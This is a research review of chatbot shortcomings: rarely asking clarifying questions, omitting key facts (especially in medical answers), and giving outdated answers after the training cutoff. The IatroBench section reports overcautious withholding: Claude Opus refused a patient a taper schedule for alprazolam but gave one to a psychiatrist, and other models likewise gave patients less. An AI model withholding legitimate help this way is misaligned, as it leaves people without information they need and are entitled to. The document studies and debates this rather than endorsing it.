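Su and Cardie tested whether models fail to ask for clarification because they don't notice that a question is ambiguous. They gave ten models 1,000 general knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they only labelled each question as ambiguous or not. The table shows results for six of the models.

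| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked when given retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

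The models asked for clarification far less often than they labelled questions ambiguous, which Su and Cardie call "knowing but not showing". The labels are weak evidence of "knowing", though. GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers had also told the models to answer the questions, which must have made them less likely to ask.

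Retrieved text made the models' answers more accurate, but it also made them ask clarifying questions even less often. Su and Cardie think models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable. For example, a page about the 1982 film *Annie* can make it look like the only version.

These models are old, and GPT-5.4 asked much more often in the deep research study, though about questions with far more missing.

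Even when a model notices that a problem is incomplete, it often can't identify what is missing. In August 2026 Huang and colleagues tested whether models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could work out what was missing from 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. On the logic problems, the models almost never judged an incomplete problem to be complete, but they tended to underestimate how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many. No model picked exactly the right facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

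The models could solve the logic problems once they had the missing facts, so their weakness was in asking for those facts rather than in reasoning. They often stopped asking too soon. When a bad first question was followed by a good one, 12 of 14 models collected enough information almost as often as when their first question was good. In medical problems, models that asked the right questions in the wrong order reached the right conclusion less often, because an early finding determines what a doctor should ask next.

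### Which causes have researchers tested?

Many researchers blame the people who rate replies during training. To a rater, a full answer looks more helpful than a clarifying question, which hasn't helped the user yet. Su and Cardie make a version of this argument, as do Liu and colleagues, but neither team tested it by changing the ratings.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) proposes a fairer way to compare clarifying questions with direct answers. A simulated user answers the clarifying question, and the rater judges the chatbot's next answer. The clarifying question wins only if it leads to a better result than the direct answer.

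Another possible cause is training on single replies, which gives a model no experience of how asking a question can help later in a conversation. The success of *Found in Conversation* is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a remedy can work even if the problem has a different cause.

Tests of chatbots may also contribute. Most use complete instructions, and a typical answer key gives no credit for a clarifying question such as "Which year do you mean?" Nobody has shown that this leads developers to train models not to ask.

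The best-tested claim is that rewards can determine how often a model asks clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) added a reward for asking about ambiguous questions, and their model went from never asking to asking about most of them. Without that reward, the rest of their method produced far fewer clarifying questions. The result comes from a small model and doesn't show which rewards shaped ChatGPT or Claude.

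### Ask, answer or state a condition?

Asking the user to clarify isn't always best. Suppose a Larkmoor resident asks which documents they need to renew the permit for "my car". This could mean a car the resident owns (probability 0.6), a company car (0.3) or a leased car (0.1), and each needs different documents. The chatbot can give the instructions for owners, ask whose name is on the registration certificate, or give the owners' instructions and say that they apply if the certificate is in the resident's name.

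The times in this example are invented. A question takes the resident 1 minute to read and answer, and the reply that follows is right. The condition takes 0.2 minutes to read. If it doesn't fit, nine residents in ten notice and spend a minute saying so, and the tenth follows the wrong instructions. A resident who follows a wrong answer loses 2 minutes if the website rejects the form at once, or 60 if they have to appeal against a fine.

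| Reply | Expected cost if an error takes 2 minutes | Expected cost if an error takes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for an owner | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 |
| Answer for an owner and state the condition | 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.64 | 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 60) = 2.96 |

With these figures, the chatbot should give the plain answer if an error wastes less than about 1.6 minutes, ask if it wastes more than 11 minutes, and otherwise answer and state its condition. Asking is the worst option when errors waste little time, and the plain answer is by far the worst when they waste a lot.

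M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general rule. The value of asking question $a$ after conversation $h$ is

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\Big] - \max_{y}\, \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

where $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is a possible reply and $U$ is its worth to the user. The formula takes the expected worth of the best reply after hearing from the user and subtracts that of the best reply available now. In Larkmoor the best immediate reply states the condition, so the question is worth 0.64 minutes when errors are cheap and 2.96 when they are expensive. It costs a minute, so it is worth asking only in the second case.

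A question is less useful when its answer leaves more uncertainty. "Is the car leased?" identifies only the rarest case, so a chatbot that asks it and otherwise assumes the resident owns the car will still be wrong 30% of the time. Calculating a question's value also requires sensible probabilities, and a model that underestimates how much information is missing, as those tested by Huang and colleagues did, will undervalue asking.

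### Teaching models to ask

Li and colleagues compared ways of getting Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to ask clarifying questions about financial tables. One question was ambiguous because it requested a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" without specifying a year, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. They scored each final answer by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

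| Method | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for an answer | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Prompt to ask every time | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompt that leaves the choice to the model | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Training on demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Demonstrations, then rewards for asking well | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The demonstrations included conversations with clarifying questions, yet the model trained on them alone never asked one. The last method adds two rewards. One gives the model 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and takes away 0.3 for failing to ask or for asking about a clear one. The other measures how useful the user's reply was:

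$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without it})$$

$P$ is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer $y^*$. If the reply raises $P$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If a vague question gets an uninformative reply, the gain is close to zero.

Even with the trained model, about six in ten clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Out of 1,000 questions in this set, about 160 are ambiguous and 840 are clear. The model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the ambiguous ones and 218 of the clear ones.

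M R and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask users about pictures they wanted it to produce. They hid details of a full description and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. The share of hidden details it recovered rose from 28% to 78%. When the model had to guess without asking anything, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

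The training also worked with real people. In a study with 76 participants, the trained model produced images somewhat closer to the target. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although each question was about 21 words longer. They could see the target picture, which is easier than having to work out what they wanted.

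### What questions do to the user

Liu and colleagues warn that users expect an immediate answer and dislike repeated requests for clarification. In the image study, participants could answer up to 15 questions per picture but typically stopped after three. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as the number of questions grew, the burden on users increased, while performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell.

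A few good questions can please users but may also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

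The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds compared with 81) and more often accepted flawed ones unchanged (52% of the time compared with 39%). Part of that gap may reflect a better fit, since only their recommendations took account of their preferences. More worryingly, among those who answered questions, people pointed out a flaw 23% of the time when it concerned something the chatbot had asked about, compared with 37% when it concerned something else.

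## How can anyone tell what an answer has left out?

The most reliable way is to list what a good answer should contain before reading the chatbot's answer, then check which items are there. A fact-checker can look up a false claim, but nothing in the text marks a missing fact. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that correctly describes a medicine's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug. The patient has no reason to look for the warning elsewhere.

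The EBU's journalists found significant missing context in 14% of news answers, but most research on omissions concerns medicine. When doctors count omissions and false statements separately, they usually find more omissions. The newest models still leave things out far more often than they contradict the evidence.

### Which omissions matter?

DeLucia and colleagues call a medical answer incomplete if an omission could lead a patient who relies on the answer to make a dangerous choice or delay treatment they need. More generally, an omission is *material* if it could harm someone likely to ask the question, or cause them to fail at what they were trying to do. In Larkmoor, leaving out the step of activating the permit online is a material omission, unlike leaving out the name of the council's software.

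An omission is harder to spot when the answer is short and correct and the user has not mentioned an illness. Suppose a user with kidney disease asks only whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot replies that an adult can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, but does not warn that ibuprofen can make kidney disease worse.

Under the definition above, whether an omission is material depends on who is likely to ask the question. Many people with kidney disease get headaches, the harm can be serious and a warning takes one sentence, so leaving it out is a material omission. Leaving out a warning about a disease that affects a few hundred people worldwide would not be material, and an answer that covered every such disease would hide the common dangers. Careful evaluators can disagree about cases between these extremes. If the test were the user's actual health,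 the same reply could be incomplete for one person and complete for the next, and nobody could grade it without seeing medical records. If the test were only the user's words, a chatbot could never be at fault for ignoring a common danger the user didn't mention.

### Recall and the combined score

With a list of key facts, an evaluator can calculate an answer's *recall*:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{key facts present in the answer}}{\text{key facts required}}$$

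Recall complements claim-level precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, of which 8 are supported, and contains 6 of 12 key facts. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

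F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An answer that consists of just one of 12 key facts, stated correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/12. The ordinary average would be 0.54, but F1 is only 0.15.

Plain recall counts all key facts equally. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a language model rate each fact's relevance and importance from 1 to 5, then convert the ratings into weights. Suppose 2 of the 12 facts are vital and have a weight of 1, while the other 10 have a weight of 0.25. An answer that includes any six facts has a plain recall of 0.5. Its weighted recall is 3/4.5, or 0.67, if it includes both vital facts and four minor ones, but 1.5/4.5, or 0.33, if all six are minor.

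A checker still has to decide whether an answer contains a given fact. Jafari and colleagues count a fact as present only if a careful reader who had nothing but the answer would be confident that the fact is true. Several sentences can together convey a fact that none of them states alone, so the checker may have to consider combinations of claims. *LongRecall* (2025) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of claims, so ten claims can form 1,023 combinations.

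The score also depends on where the list comes from. Jafari and colleagues compiled theirs automatically from Wikipedia, web searches and other reference texts. On biographies, GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 9% and a precision of 13%, although human annotators had found support for 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies in 2023. The retrieved text probably covered too little of each person's life, since the later model is unlikely to have been so much worse.

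### HealthBench

Physicians wrote the grading rubrics for HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric. A criterion for a conversation about chest pain might require advice on when to call an ambulance.

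The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the benchmark has 48,000 criteria, which cover completeness, accuracy, communication, use of context and following instructions. Each criterion carries points, and some carry negative points for things an answer should not contain. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met, so an answer earns no points for a required fact it omits, however well it reads.

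A low score can mean that the rubric includes more than a good answer needs. DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the "ideal" answers supplied with 1,281 of the conversations, and 77% of these answers met fewer than three quarters of the positive criteria.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

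Differences between strict and lenient doctors explain little of this disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a dispute, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, disputes among physicians often concerned whether to give credit to plausible answers that left the reader to infer an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan.

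### The newest results

In 2025 OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. In April 2026 it released HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of the examples come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4, running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and internet access.

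OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, performs about as well on OpenAI's health tests as the company's leading models of the time. In a review of 3,500 responses, physicians rated its answers above those of older models and other physicians, and found that it missed red flags or needed referrals less often.

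These totals mix completeness with other qualities, so they don't show how often GPT-5.5 leaves out something a patient needs. The doctors' low scores may be partly due to brevity, since a rubric gives points for every listed item and a doctor may prefer to mention only the most important ones.

Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports completeness separately. Models work through long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance staff review, and an answer passes only if it is complete and no claim contradicts the record. These were the best results in late November 2026:

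| Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |
| Completeness | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Complete, with no contradiction | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9% |

A developer who measured only accuracy would think this task almost solved.

### Looking for gaps without a list

According to The Decoder, HealthBench's grader agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, but it works from criteria that doctors wrote. DeLucia and colleagues tested whether three models, including GPT-5 Mini, could recognise incomplete medical answers without such criteria. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Doctors would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Letting the models write their own checklists did not help.

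When a model and a clinician both marked an answer as incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases and identified entirely different omissions in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician identified a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The model instead identified missing lists of symptoms that should make the user stop and conditions that rule out lifting. A program that rewrote the answer using the model's feedback would make it longer without adding the clinician's warning.

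All three models are old, and GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Newer models may also be better at finding gaps.

### Omissions in medical notes and advice

Medical notes are easier to check for omissions than open-ended answers, because the consultation transcript limits what the note could have contained. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with their transcripts. They recorded a hallucination when the note contained a sentence that the transcript did not support, and an omission when the note left out a clinically relevant sentence from the transcript. They classed an error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

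| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

Per note, there were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, and more than three times as many major ones. The percentages differ by a factor of only just over two because they have different denominators. However, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of at least one error and four omissions in notes written by people.

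Similarly, in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used AI summaries of patients' records reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

Advice has no transcript to limit what it should include, so Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) compiled lists of possible actions for *First, do NOHARM*. The lists covered 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians did.

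The study's 2026 revision covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

Strict grading probably inflates the share of omissions. The automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a consultant to spell out. The figures also measure the potential harm if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not actual injuries to patients.

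### Accuracy against completeness

A chatbot can raise its precision by dropping every claim it doubts, but some of those claims will be true and important. It can raise its recall by writing more, at the risk of adding errors. Here is how two such changes could affect the earlier example:

| Answer | Claims supported | Key facts present | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 6 of 12 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
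| Doubtful claims removed | 6 of 6 | 4 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Twice as long | 14 of 20 | 9 of 12 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The long answer has the best F1 even though it contains six unsupported claims instead of two. Whether it is the best answer depends on which facts it adds and which claims are unsupported. Three more facts about a museum's history don't make up for an invented opening time, but a drug warning that a shorter answer leaves out may make up for several small mistakes.

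*A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, an older study of intensive care records, shows a trade-off between hallucinations and omissions. Summaries by ChatGPT and Llama 2 had no hallucinations, but they made fewer factual statements and left out more than GPT-4's summaries, which had four hallucinations.

The latest models show signs of it too. On MLCR-AA, 64.8% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers were complete but only 41.7% passed, so about 23% were complete but contradicted the record somewhere. GPT-6.2 Sol, the most accurate model, did not have one of the three highest pass rates, so it can't have given complete answers more than about 43% of the time.

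Better methods can reduce both hallucinations and omissions. When Asgari and colleagues changed the instructions for writing notes, major hallucinations in 25 notes fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another change, which had the model extract the facts before writing, raised major hallucinations to 25 and major omissions to 47. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, reports that a system of several cooperating models had lower rates than a single model for both hallucinations (20.6% compared with 33.6%) and omissions (24.5% compared with 38.5%).

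Simply making answers longer is an inefficient way to reduce omissions. On one of Jafari and colleagues' question sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini made about 38, but Gemini's recall was less than two percentage points higher and its precision was ten points lower.

An important fact also counts towards a chatbot's recall, and so its F1, even if the reader misses it among the others or doesn't act on it. Wu and colleagues gave generalist physicians access to GPT-5.4 and found that they often left its appropriate suggestions out of their own plans. The physicians may have rejected some of these deliberately, but if they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's answers.

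### Who decides what is essential?

In most of these studies, doctors decide what an answer has left out. Wu and colleagues used specialists, many of them from academic medical centres, and told them to consider only medical harm to the patient. Under this rule, an answer isn't penalised for leaving out the price of a treatment, although a patient who can't afford the treatment may never take it. Eight language models generated the list of actions that the specialists rated, so the list could be missing an action that none of the models generated.

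The information an answer must include also varies by country, since emergency numbers and available medicines differ. Japanese clinicians adapted HealthBench for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), and both reviewers approved 93.6% of the resulting criteria. But another physician had already selected and edited the criteria, so this approval doesn't show that a new panel would have chosen the same ones.

Disagreement over what is essential can change a study's result. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away and the pills will last ten days. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. In five attempts, Claude Opus refused to give one, but it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways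 to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times.

Gringras calls this withholding and found that all five models he could compare gave fuller answers to doctors than to patients. The two versions of each case also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the asker's profession may not explain the whole gap.

It is debatable whether the missing schedule was a material omission. Gringras, a physician, wrote the reference answer, which includes a ten-day schedule as an emergency measure but warns that ten days is too short to come off the drug safely. The refusals received an omission score of 2 out of 4 in a detailed evaluation based on his protocol. Across the benchmark, a second grader with a simpler rubric found no harmful omission in 86.6% of the responses where the detailed evaluation had found one. Two physicians who used the simpler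 rubric agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras concludes that the rubric caused the difference, because it limits the penalty for any refusal that directs the user to practical help.

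## Why are answers out of date, and can a model tell?

A model that answers from memory can be out of date because its training text ends before the fact changed, or because it gives the older answer even though the text includes the change. In the second case, including a date in the question often produces the newer fact, but no rewording will produce it if the change isn't in the training text. Small models have internal signs that a fact has probably changed, but they often give the outdated answer anyway.

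### A six-month gap

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of specifications, lists June 2026 as the end of the model's training data and 1 September as its release date. The model was therefore about two months out of date at release, and about six months by December. Anthropic plans to keep it available until at least September 2027, when it will be 14 months out of date.

A newer model doesn't always have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June cutoff for it and the company's three other current models.

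Suppose Larkmoor's council raised its permit fee from £40 to £55 in April 2026, and the price of a visitor permit in October. In December, a resident asks Fable 5.1 about both, with web search off. The model can only guess at the new visitor price, because it changed after the training text ends. That text may include the new permit fee, but it will include the old one far more often. If the fee was £40 for three years and ten web pages a month mention it, the training text could include 360 pages with the old figure and 30 with the new one, from April to June. The 60 pages published from July to December would be too late for this model.

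People keep writing about a change long after it happens, so a model's training data always contains relatively little about the last months before its cutoff. As a result, the model's knowledge declines gradually as the cutoff approaches.

### Declared and effective cutoffs

Developers sometimes publish two dates for a model. Anthropic gives the date its training data ends and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", after which it expects the model to know less and make more mistakes. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, although Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that the training data runs to July 2025. For Fable 5.1, the two dates are the same.

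Outsiders can estimate where a model's knowledge really ends by asking it about events with known dates. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) chose 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered in advance, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and its scores closely matched those of two human graders. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score dropped.

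| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Drops in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

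Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Its declared cutoff fits the second drop but doesn't explain the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may come from successive stages of training, each using text up to a different date.

At least eleven models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, show a drop in the second half of February 2023. This casts doubt on that explanation, because nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. They may have used some of the same web text, or the questions may get harder at that point, although Grok 4 scored steadily until late 2024.

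According to other research that Pęzik and colleagues cite, effective cutoffs also come early because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old material and developers' filters fail to remove all the repeated copies.

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. gpt-oss-120b gave a date two years before its score dropped and almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI declared. The drop is also only an estimate of the cutoff. This model averaged only 0.72 on earlier events, so it may have learned little news from any period.

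Models also differed in how often they declined questions about events after their last drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of them, gpt-oss-120b 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%. All these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Unaware of the change, or aware and still wrong

A model may give an out-of-date answer because it never learned of a change, or it may have learned of the change and still given the old answer. Grading answers for timeliness, as Full Fact did, does not distinguish between the two. The two problems need different remedies, so researchers have tried to tell them apart.

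Pęzik and colleagues give an example that fits the first kind. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on higher, less protective American limits, and its answer included no hedging. The European Union adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, apparently after the model's knowledge cutoff.

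*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) sorts answers by comparing them with a dated list of everyone who has held a position. Its examples come from Llama 2 7B, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
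| Anachronism | No | Someone who left before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Shapiro) |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 (it was Luis Enrique) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it was Jelavić) |

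The answer about Pennsylvania was the best that a model with this cutoff could give from memory. The answer about Paris was out of date even by the standard of the model's own training text, because Tuchel had left before the cutoff. (An answer in the last category may not be an invention, since the list can be incomplete.)

### Signs of change inside a model

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states reveal that a fact has changed since the cutoff. They wrote 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about heads of government, football and other coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They trained a probe for each of six small models and tested it on facts not used in training. The main results use only questions about years after the cutoff, because a probe could otherwise rely on the year in the question.

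The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, while methods that look for uncertainty or error averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. For 31% of the stale-recall answers, the model was more certain than it was of a typical right answer.

A model can't contain news from after its training, so the probe must be picking up something else. One candidate is how often the fact used to change. Elbadry and colleagues tested a formula that uses nothing from inside the model:

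$$s = 1 - e^{-\rho\,(t_q - \tau)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff $\tau$, and $t_q$ is the date the question asks about. A club that replaces its coach every two years has a $\rho$ of 0.5. The formula gives a 22% chance that the coach has changed within six months after the cutoff, and a 78% chance within three years. On questions about facts that had already changed at least once, the formula scored 0.709 and the probe 0.905, so the probe detects more than the rate of change.

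To test whether the signal depends on what a particular model has learned, the researchers asked pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This doesn't settle the question, because each model had its own probe with its own training labels. A probe might learn, for example, that American states elected governors soon after one model's cutoff, without detecting anything about that model's knowledge.

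Whatever the probe detects, it could help a chatbot decide when to search. If the chatbot could check only 20% of the questions, the probe would find 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a standard measure of uncertainty. Choosing questions at random would find about 20%.

The signal is weakest for rarely mentioned facts, where a user might need it most. AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a large collection of training text, but 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest, which would presumably include a council's parking fee. The largest model tested had nine billion weights, so the study doesn't show whether the method works on a leading chatbot.

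### When the older fact wins

Even if a fact changed before the cutoff, the model may not have learned the new version. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, therefore looked for cases in which a model could demonstrably produce the newer fact. They took 8,746 occasions between 2010 and 2024 on which one person directly replaced another, for instance as head of state or chief executive, and compared the probabilities that four small base models gave to the two names. They define a *parametric temporal conflict* by two conditions:

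$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q) \quad\text{and}\quad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

Here $q$ is a plain question, such as "Who is the chief executive of this company?", and $c$ is a date from the newer holder's time in office. The older name is more probable than the newer one without the date, and clearly less probable with it. The newer name also had to reach a minimum probability with the date; otherwise, the researchers treated the fact as missing.

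Conflicts made up 4.1% to 10.3% of the transitions that passed this minimum, depending on the model. The models favoured the older name in 53% to 54% of all transitions, but only about 2% to 13% of those cases were conflicts. When these small models favoured the older name, the newer fact was usually missing or could not be elicited even with a date.

Where a conflict existed, a short prefix such as "In 2024:" made the model give the newer name in 61% to 81% of cases. These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because a similar phrase had, by definition, already worked in all of these cases. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42%, perhaps because it doesn't specify the current date.

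Models may give outdated answers because their training text repeats older facts more often than newer ones, as in Larkmoor's 360 pages. Hossain and colleagues tested this explanation only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. A better test would track one model's answers during training as mentions of the newer fact accumulate.

Their attempt to detect conflicts automatically failed, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66. So a probe may be able to detect that a fact has probably changed since the cutoff, but not that the model has a newer answer it isn't giving. A fixed list of risky questions wouldn't help much either, because only six of the 1,287 transitions that caused a conflict in at least one model did so in all four.

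### Vietnam's new map

Small base models are a poor guide to the chatbots people use, but a reform in Vietnam allowed researchers to test newer models. On 1 July 2025 the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models, including several current ones, which province various old addresses were in.

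A model counted as having learned about the reform if it named only the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question began "After the 2025 reorganisation". At least 20 models passed. Without that opening, 14 of the 20 named only the new province at most 11% of the time. When the question began with just a date ("As of" and a recent month), six of the 20 got every address right, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rose only to 20%.

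The 11% figure makes some models look worse than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the new province in 2% of its answers, but in 70% it named the old province and then mentioned the change, which might be the most useful reply for someone with an old address. Only 14% of its answers gave the old province without indicating that it had changed.

A question that names an abolished district also encourages a model to answer from the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore asked about wards using names valid under the new map, without mentioning a district. For names that had also existed before the reform, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of their answers, so their answers largely depended on the question's wording. Claude Haiku 5.5 still gave the old province for 49% of these names, and a DeepSeek model did so for 82%.

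Mentioning the reform in a question can make a model seem to know about it when it doesn't. MiniMax-M3 went from no correct answers to 43% when the question mentioned a reorganisation, but adding only a date hardly helped. The model was probably guessing which neighbouring province had absorbed the old one.

### What a date in the prompt changes

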